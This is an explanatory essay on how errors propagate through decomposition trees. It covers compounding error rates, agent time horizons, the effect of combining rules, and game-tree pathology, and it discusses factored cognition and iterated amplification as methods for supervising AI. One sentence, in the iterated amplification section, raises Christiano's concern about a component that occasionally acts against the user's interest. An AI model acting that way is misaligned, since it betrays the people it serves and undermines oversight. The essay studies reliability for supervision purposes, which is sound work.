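# How errors spread, compound and cancel in decomposition trees

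## Decomposition trees and the kinds of error in them

A decomposition tree is a way to answer a hard question by answering easier ones. Someone splits the question into subquestions, splits those again where they are still too hard, answers the ones at the bottom directly, and then uses the answers at each level to answer the question above. People plan budgets and track down faults this way. Artificial intelligence researchers have made it an explicit method, partly to get more work out of AI systems and partly to supervise them. How well it serves either purpose depends a good deal on how errors spread, since a wrong answer near the bottom may spoil the final result or make no difference to it.

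### A tree of thirteen questions

A family wonders whether to replace its old petrol car with a particular used electric one. The family can't look up the answer, but it can decide to buy the electric car if it would cost less over five years, could make the winter drive to the grandparents, and could charge at home. Each of these three subquestions splits into three smaller ones that the family can answer with a phone call or a few minutes of searching.

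| Subquestion | Smaller questions, with their true answers | Rule for combining them |
|---|---|---|
| A. Would the electric car cost less over five years? | A1. Price after selling the old car: €9,000<br>A2. Saving on fuel: €7,500<br>A3. Saving on tax, insurance and repairs: €3,000 | Yes if the two savings together exceed the price |
| B. Can it make the winter drive to the grandparents? | B1. Length of the drive: 260 km<br>B2. Winter range on one charge: 240 km<br>B3. Working fast charger on the way: yes | Yes if the range covers the drive, or if there is a charger on the way |
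| C. Can the family charge it at home? | C1. Own parking space: yes<br>C2. Wiring that can carry a charger: yes<br>C3. Landlord's permission: yes | Yes only if all three answers are yes |

On these facts the family should buy. The savings of €10,500 exceed the price of €9,000. The range is 20 km shorter than the drive, but the charger makes up the difference, and the family can charge at home.

The question at the top is the *root*. Each question, together with the work that somebody does on it, is a *node*, and the nodes that somebody answers directly, without further splitting, are *leaves*. One root, three subquestions and nine leaves make 13 nodes. *Depth* is the number of levels below the root, here two, and *breadth* is the number of subquestions per split, here three. Trees grow fast with depth. If every split has b subquestions and there are d levels below the root, the number of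 nodes is

1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ = (bᵈ⁺¹ − 1) / (b − 1),

which gives 13 for the car, 40 with one more level of threes and 121 with two more. In practice trees often come out lopsided, because some questions need more splitting than others.

### Splitting, answering and combining

A leaf needs only an answer. Each of the other four nodes in the car tree needs a *split*, the choice of subquestions that should settle it, and later a *combining step*, which turns the subanswers into an answer. *ROMA* (2026), a framework for building AI systems that work through such trees, assigns these jobs to separate components. An Atomizer decides whether a question needs splitting, a Planner splits it, Executors answer the leaves and an Aggregator combines the answers. The division is just as useful for a family buying a car, because each job can go wrong in a different way.

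Suppose that whoever splits the cost question forgets to ask about tax, insurance and repairs, and asks about the length of the warranty instead. Helpers answer all three leaves correctly. The comparison is now €7,500 of savings against a price of €9,000, so the answer to the cost question is "no". Every statement in that branch is true and the arithmetic is right; the error comes from leaving out the question about tax, insurance and repairs. The split therefore fails ROMA's requirement that the Planner's subtasks be mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive, meaning without overlaps or gaps.

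A mistake can also occur at a leaf. Suppose the helper who reads the lease misreads a clause about satellite dishes as covering car chargers, and reports that the landlord forbids chargers. Charging at home is possible only if all three answers are yes, so this false "no" makes the final answer "no" whatever the other two answers are.

Combining can fail even when all the sub-answers are correct. Suppose the person answering the question about the drive to the grandparents has the correct distance (260) and range (240), and knows there is a working charger. They notice that 240 is less than 260 and answer "no" without considering the charger.

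Any one of these mistakes turns "buy" into "don't buy", and the family could not tell from the final answer alone which had happened. *ROMA* cites much the same difficulty as a reason to record every plan, answer and combination in a log structured like the tree. Without such a log, developers have no principled way to trace a failure near the end of a long run back to its source.

Subanswers can't always be combined by mechanical rules like those in the table. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) sketch a tree for comparing two public transit designs in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. It has branches for usefulness, cost and risk, which they think could each be split further. They note that combining the answers takes value judgments, for example about which risks are acceptable. Two careful people could combine the same correct subanswers differently, and we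 would need an outside standard to call either of them mistaken. The car tree has such a standard only because the family fixed its rules in advance.

### Local and inherited errors

The helper with the lease made a mistake, but the person who then answered the question about home charging reasoned correctly from the reported ban to "no". A *local error* is a mistake made at a node whose inputs were correct. An *inherited error* is a wrong answer at a node caused by a wrong subanswer it received. Leaves receive no subanswers, so their errors are always local. Forgetting the insurance costs is a local error at the cost question, where the split was made, although the harm shows only once the answers come back.

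The single mistake about the lease produces three wrong answers in the tree, at the leaf, the charging question and the root. Counting wrong answers would therefore make the helpers look three times as careless as they were. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction in the written reasoning of language models (AI systems that produce text). It separates native errors, such as a miscalculation or a faulty inference within a step, from accumulation errors, where the step is valid in itself but at least one of its premises is wrong.

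*AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding mistakes in reasoning about sound recordings, adds a rule for classifying steps that follow an earlier mistake. If an early step falsely reports a dog's bark and a later step uses the bark to choose an answer, annotators attribute the later step's error to the original mishearing rather than to bad reasoning. A later step that only restates the situation, without building further on the false bark, counts as correct.

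A wrong subanswer can leave the answer above it unchanged, which is called *masking*. If a helper wrongly gives the car's winter range as 200 km, the answer about the grandparents stays "yes", because it depends on the charger. If another helper puts the price €1,000 too high, at €10,000, the savings of €10,500 still exceed it. Nobody corrected these errors, and probably nobody noticed them. If the charger had been out of order, the true answer would have been "no" whatever range the helper reported, and a price error of €2,000 would have made the car seem unaffordable.

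Masking is easy to confuse with restoration error, in which a node has the right value but a wrong computation behind it. Under masking, the computation is sound and the bad input happens not to matter. The term "restoration error" comes from *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023), which compares a language model's calculation with the correct one, node by node. The person at the grandparents question would make a restoration error if, after being falsely told that there is no charger, they also misread 240 km as 340 and so answered "yes". The paper defines a propagation error as any node with a sound computation and a wrong input, which, read literally, includes masked errors as well as inherited ones. Its graphs also run in the opposite direction from a decomposition tree, so a node's "parents" are its inputs and the "leaf" is the final output.

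The *node error rate* is the chance of a local error at a node, and *root accuracy* is the share of questions for which the final answer is right. Using a single node error rate for a whole tree is a simplification, since looking up a distance is easier than weighing costs, and a node that both splits a question and combines the answers can make an error at either step.

Where an error occurs matters even when the error rate is the same everywhere. As the facts stand, the answer about home charging depends on all three of its leaves, while the answer about the drive depends only on the charger. If errors are rare and equally likely at every leaf, they will make the charging answer wrong roughly three times as often as the answer about the drive.

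### Factored cognition and iterated amplification

This first became a pressing problem in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. People usually train such systems by showing them good answers or by judging the answers they give. Neither works well when the task is too hard for those people. Christiano and colleagues give economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples. *Factored cognition*, one proposed way around this, means breaking a piece of thinking into many small, mostly independent tasks, in the hope that each will be easy enough for a person or a weak model to do and for somebody to supervise.

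The idea is easiest to see in a thought experiment from *Factored Cognition*, by Ought, a non-profit that set out to study whether such splitting works. A person has 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question, and may delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves, each of whom also has 15 minutes. If every copy can delegate to 100 more copies, two levels of delegation produce a tree of up to 10,101 nodes in which nobody works for more than 15 minutes.

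In a 2018 talk, Ought described a version for real people. Each subquestion goes to a different person, who works in a separate workspace and sees the question and the answers to any subquestions they ask, but not the rest of the tree. A budget limits how far each person can delegate. The method is attractive for alignment because its reasoning can be inspected. A later Ought tutorial contrasts supervising the reasoning steps directly with training based only on final results.

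*Iterated amplification* (Christiano et al., 2018) turns the tree into a training procedure. A human takes a question, asks copies of a model a series of subquestions, and uses their answers to write a final answer. The subanswers only have to help the human answer the question. The model then learns to produce the final answer directly, and the improved model supplies the copies for the next round. Each round needs only one level of splitting, but the copies carry what they learned from earlier rounds, so if all goes well the trained model approximates a vast tree of human helpers. Training hides the tree, however, and a wrong subanswer that goes uncorrected in one round becomes training data and may return as a leaf answer in the next.

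Paul Christiano warned in 2016 that combining many slightly fallible decisions can produce a whole that is more capable but less reliable than any of them. Repeating the process could make failure almost certain, even if its probability started very small. He was concerned with failures more serious than ordinary mistakes, in which a component that nearly always acts in the user's interest occasionally acts against it. He suggested having several copies of the component deliberate and vote.

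Trees of this kind have now been implemented in software as well as proposed. In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) train AI agents (systems that carry out tasks through a series of actions) to launch copies of themselves on subtasks, and the copies can launch further copies. One of their examples is planning a trip. The model chooses how many subtasks to create, what to put in them and how to use the results, so it can go wrong at every point where the car-buying family can.

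### Chains and trees

Much of the evidence on how errors spread comes from chains, in which each step builds on the steps before it. Language models produce chains when they reason step by step in a single pass, which is called chain of thought. In the simplest chain, each step's only input is the result of the step before, so the chain is a tree of breadth one. If there are 13 such steps, an error in the first must pass through 12 more before it reaches the answer. The car tree also has 13 nodes, but no leaf is more than two steps from the root.

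The branches of a tree may also back each other up. If the car's range is too short, or somebody gets it wrong, the answer can still hold because of the charger. How much this helps depends on the combining rule. The question about home charging requires three yeses, so each additional leaf is one more thing that can fail, as each additional step is in a chain. Findings about chains therefore apply best to a single path from leaf to root, or to trees in which every part has to hold. They are a less reliable guide where one branch can make up for another.

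Chains and trees also differ in the context each step is given. *Question decomposition improves the faithfulness of model generated reasoning* distinguishes two ways a model can use the same kind of subquestion. It can write all its subquestions and answers in one pass, or it can answer each subquestion in a fresh context. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, accept that mistakes in subtasks may spread upward as a tree gets deeper, but argue that an equally long chain has the same risk. They see a partial advantage in the tree because a finished subtask passes up only its answer and its working is discarded, so a false start in one branch cannot mislead the others.

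Passing up only the answers protects against bad working but not against bad answers, so the false report on the lease still reaches the person who combines the answers about home charging. It probably has a drawback too, because that person never sees the lease and so can't notice that the clause was about satellite dishes. In a chain, the earlier working stays on the page, so the mistake might be caught at a later step.

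The distinction between chains and trees is not sharp. Mukherjee and colleagues point out that a step in a written mathematical solution depends on only a few of the steps before it. When they link each step to its premises, the solution becomes a branching graph in which a mistake can affect only the steps that depend on it. In *ROMA*, by contrast, one subtask can wait for the result of another at the same level. For example, one subtask finds the highest-scoring player and the next looks up that player's age. A wrong name produces a wrong age, so the error spreads across a level before it moves up the tree.

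## Why small error rates compound, and what the argument assumes

Suppose that everyone working on the car tree is right 95% of the time, and that a mistake at any of its 13 nodes spoils the final answer. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that the family gets a correct answer is 0.95¹³, or about 51%.

With p for the chance that a node is free of local error, and N for the number of nodes, the general formula is

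root accuracy = pᴺ.

The best-known version of the argument is about language models, which produce text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. In 2023 the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that if every token has the same independent chance of being wrong, the chance of a correct output shrinks exponentially as the output gets longer. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual example, in which a model with an error rate of 1% per token gets a 100-token answer entirely correct only about 37% of the time.

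Small error rates compound faster in a tree, because each new level multiplies the number of nodes. The table shows full trees with three subquestions per split.

| Depth | Nodes | Root accuracy at 95% per node | At 99% | At 99.9% | Needed per node for 95% at the root |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 | 51% | 88% | 99% | 99.61% |
| 3 | 40 | 13% | 67% | 96% | 99.87% |
| 4 | 121 | 0.2% | 30% | 89% | 99.958% |
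| 5 | 364 | practically 0 | 2.6% | 69% | 99.986% |

The last column comes from turning the formula round. To reach a root accuracy of R, each node needs

p = R^(1/N).

For a target of 95%, this allows about one error in 780 pieces of work with 40 nodes, and about one in 7,100 with 364 nodes. Few people work that carefully, and checking whether someone does would take a very long test.

### Small gains and long tasks

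The same formula can also give the number of steps that a worker of known reliability can manage. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, call this the horizon length. If each step succeeds with probability p, the chance of getting through a whole task falls to s after roughly

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. At 99% per step, the chance of a perfect run falls to one half after 69 steps. At 99.5% it takes 138 steps, and at 99.9% it takes 693. Halving the error rate doubles the length of the task, however small the error rate already was.

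Compounding also magnifies small improvements. Raising a model's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.5% roughly doubles the number of steps it can be expected to complete before making an error, but the gain looks minor on a test of single steps. Sinha and colleagues argue that short tests can therefore give a false impression that progress in AI is slowing down.

A longer horizon helps trees less than chains if we count in levels. A worker with a horizon of 69 nodes has better than even odds of completing a full three-way tree with three levels below the root (40 nodes), but not one with four (121 nodes). Doubling the horizon to 138 nodes makes the fourth level possible at those odds. Adding a fifth level at even odds would require cutting the error rate per node to about 0.19%.

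### Four premises

The formula rests on four assumptions:

- Every node must be right for the final answer to be right.
- Errors at different nodes are independent, so a mistake in one place says nothing about the chance of a mistake elsewhere.
- The error rate is constant: the same at every node, and the same in large trees as in small ones.
- Nobody corrects anything.

pᴺ is the chance that a tree contains no local errors. It equals root accuracy only if any local error makes the root answer wrong, and in the car tree some errors are masked. The gap can be large. A tree of 364 nodes, each 99% accurate, is free of errors 2.6% of the time, but random guessing would answer a yes-or-no root question correctly half the time.

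Correcting errors, either by answering a question several times or by going back to repair a bad answer, also raises root accuracy above the formula's prediction. But errors that cause further errors don't change the prediction, because under the formula one mistake is already enough to make the root answer wrong.

Independence and constancy are less obvious. Both are often false, and when they fail the effect can go in either direction.

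### When errors occur together

Some questions are harder than others at every level of the tree. A family that asks about a rare import, for example, may struggle to find its price, range and insurance quotes, all of which are easy to find for a common car. Errors at different nodes of the same tree therefore tend to occur together, even if no error causes another.

Suppose half the questions in a collection are easy, with each node right 99% of the time, and half are hard, with each node right 91% of the time. The average is still 95%. With 13 nodes per tree, 88% of the easy trees and 29% of the hard ones are flawless, which makes 59% overall. The product formula, applied to the average, gives 51%. With 40 nodes, the true figure is 35% and the formula gives 13%. With 364 nodes, about 1.3% of trees are still flawless, nearly all of them on easy questions, while the formula gives fewer than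 one in a hundred million.

Averaging over easy and hard questions gives a higher accuracy at the root than you would get by applying the average per-node accuracy to every question, because pᴺ rises more steeply as p approaches 1. In a tree of 13 nodes, raising per-node accuracy from 95% to 99% adds 36 percentage points at the root, while lowering it from 95% to 91% subtracts only 22.

This holds only when difficulty varies between questions. If easy and hard nodes are in the same tree, the variation slightly lowers the chance of a flawless tree. A tree with 20 nodes at 99% accuracy and 20 at 91% is flawless 12.4% of the time, compared with 12.9% for a tree with 40 nodes at 95%.

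Root accuracy could be anywhere from 35% to 95%, depending on how errors correlate across the 13 nodes of a tree. If the nodes were always right together or wrong together, root accuracy would be 95%, the same as for a single node. If no tree ever had more than one error, 65% of trees (13 × 5%) would contain an error, and root accuracy would be 35%. The product formula gives 51%, but the node error rate alone doesn't determine where in that range a real tree falls.

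Correlation between errors raises the average chance of a flawless tree, but it doesn't help someone with a hard question, whose 40-node tree still has only a 2% chance of being flawless.

### Error rates on longer tasks

The best data on how success rates fall as tasks get longer come from METR, a research non-profit that tests AI agents on tasks mostly drawn from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time. The agents usually work several times faster than the experts. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models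 had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

Human working time can serve as a rough count of steps. On that basis Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of the task. In survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last, this chance is the hazard rate, and when it is constant, success decays like a radioactive element. If the 50% horizon is h, the chance of completing a task of length t is

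0.5^(t/h).

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. Ord explained this with the product formula, reasoning that long tasks consist of many subtasks and that failing any of them fails the whole task.

The model makes a checkable prediction, which is that the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data at the time, the two figures were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered that close enough, given the noise. Human performance fitted less well. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and still more than 20% of the time on tasks of twelve hours, where a constant hazard rate would leave about 0.4%. (The paper gives 6.25%, apparently because it halves the success rate with each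 doubling of length instead of squaring it.)

In February 2026 Ord withdrew the hypothesis. Gus Hamilton had refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has one more parameter, k. The chance of success becomes

0.5^((t/h)^k).

The hazard rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reports that Hamilton found k significantly below 1 for every model, clustered around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. With k at 0.6, an agent's hazard rate ten hours into a task is about 40% of its rate after one hour. Ord found the evidence convincing because every model deviated in the same direction, though an extra parameter always improves the fit somewhat.

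Jacob Hilton, in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, offers a different reading, in which length matters because a longer task is more likely to contain one very hard subtask. Imagine drawing a random number for the difficulty of each subtask, and a batch of random numbers from the same distribution for the model's ability. The model succeeds if its largest number beats the task's largest. Since every number drawn is equally likely to be the largest of all, the chance of success is the model's share of the draws. If the number of subtasks is proportional to the task's length, this comes to

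1 / (1 + t/h).

Hilton checked this against METR's fitted curves. The model predicts a slope of 1, and the slopes for 14 AI models ranged from 0.71 to 1.13. Most were a little under 1, as they would be if human working time is a noisy measure of the number of subtasks. The human slope was 0.56.

The table compares the chance of success under each model for workers with the same 50% horizon.

| Length of task relative to the 50% horizon | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 (AI agents) | Weibull, k = 0.37 (humans) | Hardest subtask decides |
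|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 99.3% | 96% | 88% | 99.0% |
| 1/10 | 93% | 84% | 74% | 91% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 6% | 20% | 31% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 6% | 20% | 9% |

All the alternatives to a constant hazard rate predict higher success rates on long tasks. Most predict noticeably lower success rates on short tasks, which are what a decomposition tree is meant to consist of. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, a constant hazard rate implies 99% reliability on tasks of up to about 23 minutes. Hilton's formula gives 16 minutes, and a Weibull curve with k at 0.6 gives less than a minute and a half. Someone splitting a large job into pieces that an agent could do with 99% reliability would therefore need very different piece sizes depending on which curve was right.

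The data can't settle this. METR fits a log-logistic curve, which has the same general form as Hilton's but lets the slope vary. According to Ord, it fits slightly better than the Weibull, but its 99% horizon is 20 times longer. He leans towards the Weibull because he finds it more plausible in advance, but calls the 99% horizons deeply uncertain. METR doesn't report them, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

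### Does the hazard rate really fall?

The claim that agents become more reliable as a task goes on rests on curves that compare success on short tasks with success on long ones. A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curves without any agent becoming more reliable, as Ord pointed out in a footnote to the original paper.

In the earlier collection of questions, the average error rate at the first node is 5%. Among trees whose first 13 nodes are all correct, three quarters belong to easy questions, so the average error rate at the next node is 3%. After 40 correct nodes, it is 1.3%. Each question's error rate stays the same throughout, but the average falls because trees for hard questions are more likely to contain an earlier error and so be excluded.

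METR's tasks do look like such a mixture. An agent based on GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 AI systems and 228 tasks. If only task length mattered and each run were independent, all of a system's runs at a task would have the same outcome in about 60% of cases. They had the same outcome in 83%. An agent's success therefore depends a good deal on which task it gets, and task length explains only some of that.

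Nguyen and Fithian also found that difficulty grows unevenly with task length. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI systems. Outside that range, difficulty rises roughly with the logarithm of the time people take. By contrast, if the hazard rate were constant, an agent that succeeds on 90% of three-minute tasks would succeed on only 35% of thirty-minute ones.

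The measurements of human time are uncertain. The pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) and found that the doubling time hardly changed under any variation of the analysis. The horizons were less certain, because a systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

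A cleaner test of whether the error rate stays constant makes every step equally difficult. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, a model's chance of a perfect run would take 69 turns to fall to about 50%. For Qwen3-32B, the best of the models, it fell below 50% within 15 turns.

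Accuracy per turn dropped during the task, partly because models that had made mistakes went on to make more. But it also dropped when the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with correct ones, so the length of the record caused some of the drop. The error rate therefore rose when difficulty was held fixed, which makes it more likely that at least part of the apparent fall in the error rate in METR's data comes from mixing easy and hard tasks.

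Those models had to answer without reasoning first. Models that could reason first did far better, and GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. A tree whose nodes each start with a fresh context may also avoid some of the problem.

It is also unclear how much METR's results apply to trees. METR deliberately excludes work that splits easily into independent parts. It would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task for METR is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem. That resembles a chain, so the curves above are probably a better guide to how reliably an agent can answer one large leaf than to what happens when many subanswers are combined.

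### When only a few steps matter

Arbuzov and colleagues object that the product formula gives every step the same weight. In a long text, they argue, a small number of key tokens carry the facts, the logical connections and the changes of topic, while the rest follow almost automatically from grammar and context. They split a text of n tokens into k key tokens with one error rate and the others with a much lower one:

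P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k).

In one measurement, about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depended on distant context. If the same share of nodes matters in a tree of 364, there are 33 key nodes. If each of these has a 1% error rate and the others are never wrong, root accuracy is 72%, compared with 2.6% under the simple formula.

This reply is weaker than it looks, because most of the improvement comes from removing most of the errors. The average error rate in the new tree is only 0.09%, and a tree with that rate at every node would also reach 72% root accuracy. Concentrating the same number of errors on fewer nodes doesn't help if each error still makes the root wrong. If the average stays at 1% and all the errors fall on the 33 key nodes, each of those nodes is wrong 11% of the time and root accuracy is about 2%.

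The objection works if errors at the other nodes occur but are harmless. Arbuzov and colleagues believe this is often so, since a clumsy synonym rarely ruins an argument, although their formula still requires the ordinary tokens to be right. If all 364 nodes are wrong 1% of the time but only 33 of them affect the answer, root accuracy is 72% without any node becoming more accurate.

Reliability can fall more slowly than exponentially if the number of key steps grows more slowly than the task. Arbuzov and colleagues describe three such cases. If key steps increase with the logarithm of the task's length, reliability falls as a power of the length, which is much slower than exponential decay. If they increase with its square root, the decay is in between. If they stop increasing at some point, reliability stops falling. A fixed share of 9% fits none of these cases, because doubling the text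 would double the number of key tokens. The decay would still be exponential, but about eleven times slower. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesize slower growth, but acknowledge that nobody has yet measured the number of key tokens and both error rates together on one benchmark.

In a decomposition tree, the rules for combining answers determine which nodes matter. If every question needs a "yes" from all its subquestions, and all the true answers are "yes", then all 364 nodes matter and the product formula is about right. Suppose instead that one leaf settles its parent question, as the charger settles the question about the grandparents, and that each answer settles the question above it, up to the root. Then only errors at that leaf or at the five nodes on the path above it, including the root, can change the final answer. If each of these six nodes is correct 99% of the time, all six are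 correct 94% of the time.

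## How the way answers are combined lets errors through or stops them

The product formula assumes that every node must be right. Whether that is true depends on how the answers are combined. Each combining step acts as a function that turns the error rate of the subanswers into the error rate of the answer above them. Applying the function once per level gives the error rate at the root. For now, suppose that errors in different subanswers are independent and that combining them introduces no new errors.

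### Four rules, level by level

Take a question with three subanswers, each wrong with probability e.

- **All must be right.** A journey by three trains works only if the traveller has all three connections right.
- **One right answer is enough, and can be recognised.** Three helpers follow different clues to a forgotten password, and the right one opens the file. If there were no file to try, picking one of the three blindly would be wrong as often as a single helper.
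- **The majority decides.** A mechanic looks at three signs of a worn battery, all of which point the same way if read correctly.
- **Parity.** Three switches control one lamp, and each flip turns it on or off. One misremembered flip gives the wrong answer, but two cancel out.

The table starts with leaves that are wrong 10% of the time.

| Rule | Error rate one level up | One level | Two levels | Three levels | Leaf error rate that gives 10% one level up |
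|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All must be right | 1 − (1 − e)³ | 27% | 61% | 94% | 3.5% |
| One recognisable right answer | e³ | 0.1% | one in a billion | practically 0 | 46% |
| Majority | 3e² − 2e³ | 2.8% | 0.23% | 0.0016% | 20% |
| Parity | (1 − (1 − 2e)³) / 2 | 24% | 43% | 49.9% | 3.6% |

Parity levels off at 50%, where the answer is no better than a coin toss. An exact running total is like parity in that any single slip changes it, but two slips rarely cancel to the last digit, so its error rate is closer to 27%. (An estimate that only has to be roughly right is more forgiving.)

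The last column shows when splitting a question reduces errors. If a direct answer would be wrong 10% of the time, splitting the question into three parts that must all be right helps only if each part is wrong less than 3.5% of the time. Under majority rule, splitting can help even if each part is wrong almost twice as often as the direct answer.

People do slip while combining. If the answer is yes or no and the combining step flips it with probability c, the error rate one level up becomes

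c + (1 − 2c) × f(e),

where f is the function for the rule. With c at 1%, the majority tree no longer heads for zero. Its error rate falls from 10% to 3.7%, 1.4% and 1.06%, and settles at about 1.03% however many levels follow. The root is then almost as reliable as a single combining step, although the tree may contain thousands of them. John von Neumann used this kind of recursion in the 1950s to study circuits built from unreliable parts.

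### When an AND hides an error

It is tempting to read "yes only if all three are yes" as "all three must be right". They are the same only when all three true answers are yes. Suppose the landlord really does forbid chargers. The family can't charge at home, and a mistake about the wiring makes no difference. With each subanswer wrong 10% of the time, the error rate of the AND depends on how many of the true answers are no:

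| True answers | What has to happen for the AND to be wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Three yes | At least one false no | 27.1% |
| Two yes, one no | The no turns into a yes and both yeses survive | 8.1% |
| One yes, two no | Both noes turn into yeses and the yes survives | 0.9% |
| Three no | All three turn into yeses | 0.1% |

An OR shows the reverse pattern because it needs only one yes. It is least likely to be wrong when every correct answer is yes, and most likely when every correct answer is no, since a single mistaken yes then makes the result wrong. The error rate of majority rule also depends on the correct answers. The 2.8% in the first table assumes that all three correct answers agree; if they split two to one, the majority is wrong 17% of the time.

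Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau (2018), in *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search*, work out the same cases for an OR with two inputs. If each input is wrong 10% of the time, the OR is wrong 1% of the time when both true answers are yes, 9% when only one is, and 19% when neither is. Only in the last case is the OR wrong more often than its inputs. They argue that any game worth playing must include such cases, since without them one player would always win. The same applies to other questions, because an OR never meets this case only if its true answer is always yes.

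Their worked example has two levels. A root question is an OR of two subquestions, B and C. B is an AND of two leaves that both say yes, so it is wrong 19% of the time. C is also an AND, but one of its leaves says no, and it is wrong 9% of the time. The root says yes because of B, and is mistaken if B is wrong and C is not:

0.19 × 0.91 = 17.3%.

If somebody answers B directly instead, with the same 10% error rate as a leaf, the root's error rate drops to 9.1%. Splitting B therefore made the root less accurate, while splitting C helped slightly, even though the two questions have the same form.

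### Sensitivity

The *sensitivity* of a combining step to one of its subanswers is the chance that changing that subanswer changes the result. For parity, it is always 1. For an AND of three subanswers, it is the chance that the other two are both yes. That chance is 1 if all the subanswers are yes, but 1/4 if they are independent and equally likely to be yes or no. For a majority of three such independent subanswers, the sensitivity is 1/2, the chance that the other two disagree.

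When errors are rare, the error rate one level up is roughly

b × s × e,

where b is the breadth and s the sensitivity. A slip at one leaf reaches the root of a tree with d levels with probability sᵈ, if sensitivity is the same everywhere, but there are bᵈ leaves where a slip could happen. Errors therefore grow on the way up if b × s is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1. With coin-toss answers, b × s is 3 for parity, 1.5 for a majority of three and 0.75 for an AND of three. The exact error rates one level up, starting from 10%, are 24%, 13.6% and 6.8%.

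A majority vote reduces errors when the subanswers are all evidence about the same fact, but increases them when the subanswers are unrelated and the vote is often close.

Part of the AND's low error rate comes from its answer being easy to guess. An AND of three coin tosses is "yes" only one time in eight. Two levels up, it is "yes" one time in 512, so somebody who ignored the tree and always answered "no" would be wrong 0.20% of the time. The tree, with leaves wrong 10% of the time, is wrong 0.24% of the time, and it answers "yes" in only 39% of the cases where "yes" is correct. A tree can therefore have a low error rate at the root and still be useless for the questions somebody wanted to ask.

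### Game trees

The oldest detailed study of this problem comes from programs that play board games. A position is won for a player if, on their turn, at least one move leads to a won position (an OR) or, on the opponent's turn, every move does (an AND). A game tree is therefore a decomposition tree in which ORs and ANDs alternate. The full tree is usually far too large to search, so a program using *minimax* search stops after some number of moves, estimates how good each position there is, and passes the estimates up the tree by taking the highest at its own turns and the lowest at the opponent's.

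Nau (1980) proved in *Pathology on Game Trees* that for infinitely many game trees, searching deeper makes the choice of move worse. If the estimates have independent errors and the search stops before the end of the game, the choice approaches a random pick as the search deepens, because all the available moves receive the same value more and more often. Deeper search had made chess programs stronger, and almost everyone had assumed that it helped in general.

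In the simplest of his trees, the player has one good move and one bad one wherever the choice matters. By the formulas above, an OR with one true yes passes on nearly every false no. The AND below it, if true, has two true yeses and comes out wrong if either is misjudged, which almost doubles the error rate. False yeses grow in the same way, with AND and OR swapped. Starting from 10%, the error rate is about 17% after two levels, 27% after four and 35 to 38% after six.

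This could have been a quirk of an invented tree with invented errors, so Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, used a game that Judea Pearl had devised for another purpose. The board is a grid of randomly placed ones and zeros. Two players take turns cutting it in half, one vertically and the other horizontally, and discarding one of the halves, until a single square decides who wins. Counting the ones that remain is a sensible way to judge a position, and it becomes much more accurate towards the end. When one half is a win and the other a loss, looking one move ahead picks the winning half 59% of the time with 15 moves to go and 95% of the time with three to go.

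Even so, searching deeper made correct choices less likely until the search could determine the outcome. With 14 moves to go, the chance of choosing correctly fell from 60% when looking one move ahead to 57.5% at five moves and 50% at twelve. At thirteen, the search could determine the outcome and was always right.

The game also has a tipping point at about 38.2% ones: on a large board, the player who moves last almost always has a forced win above that share and almost never has one below it. Nau set the share at the tipping point to give both players a chance. Suppose a program misjudges 10% of single positions at random, in either direction. Because there are more zeros than ones to misjudge, the apparent share of wins rises to 40.6%, which is past the tipping point. Sixteen levels up, 93% of positions look won, while the true share is still 38%. Most moves then look equally good, and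 the program can only choose among them at random.

Searching deeper is more likely to worsen choices when each move offers more options. In Nau's *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing* (1983), looking four moves ahead instead of one raised the share of correct choices from 81% to 83% in games six moves long with two options per move. With five options per move, it lowered the share from 64% to 58%.

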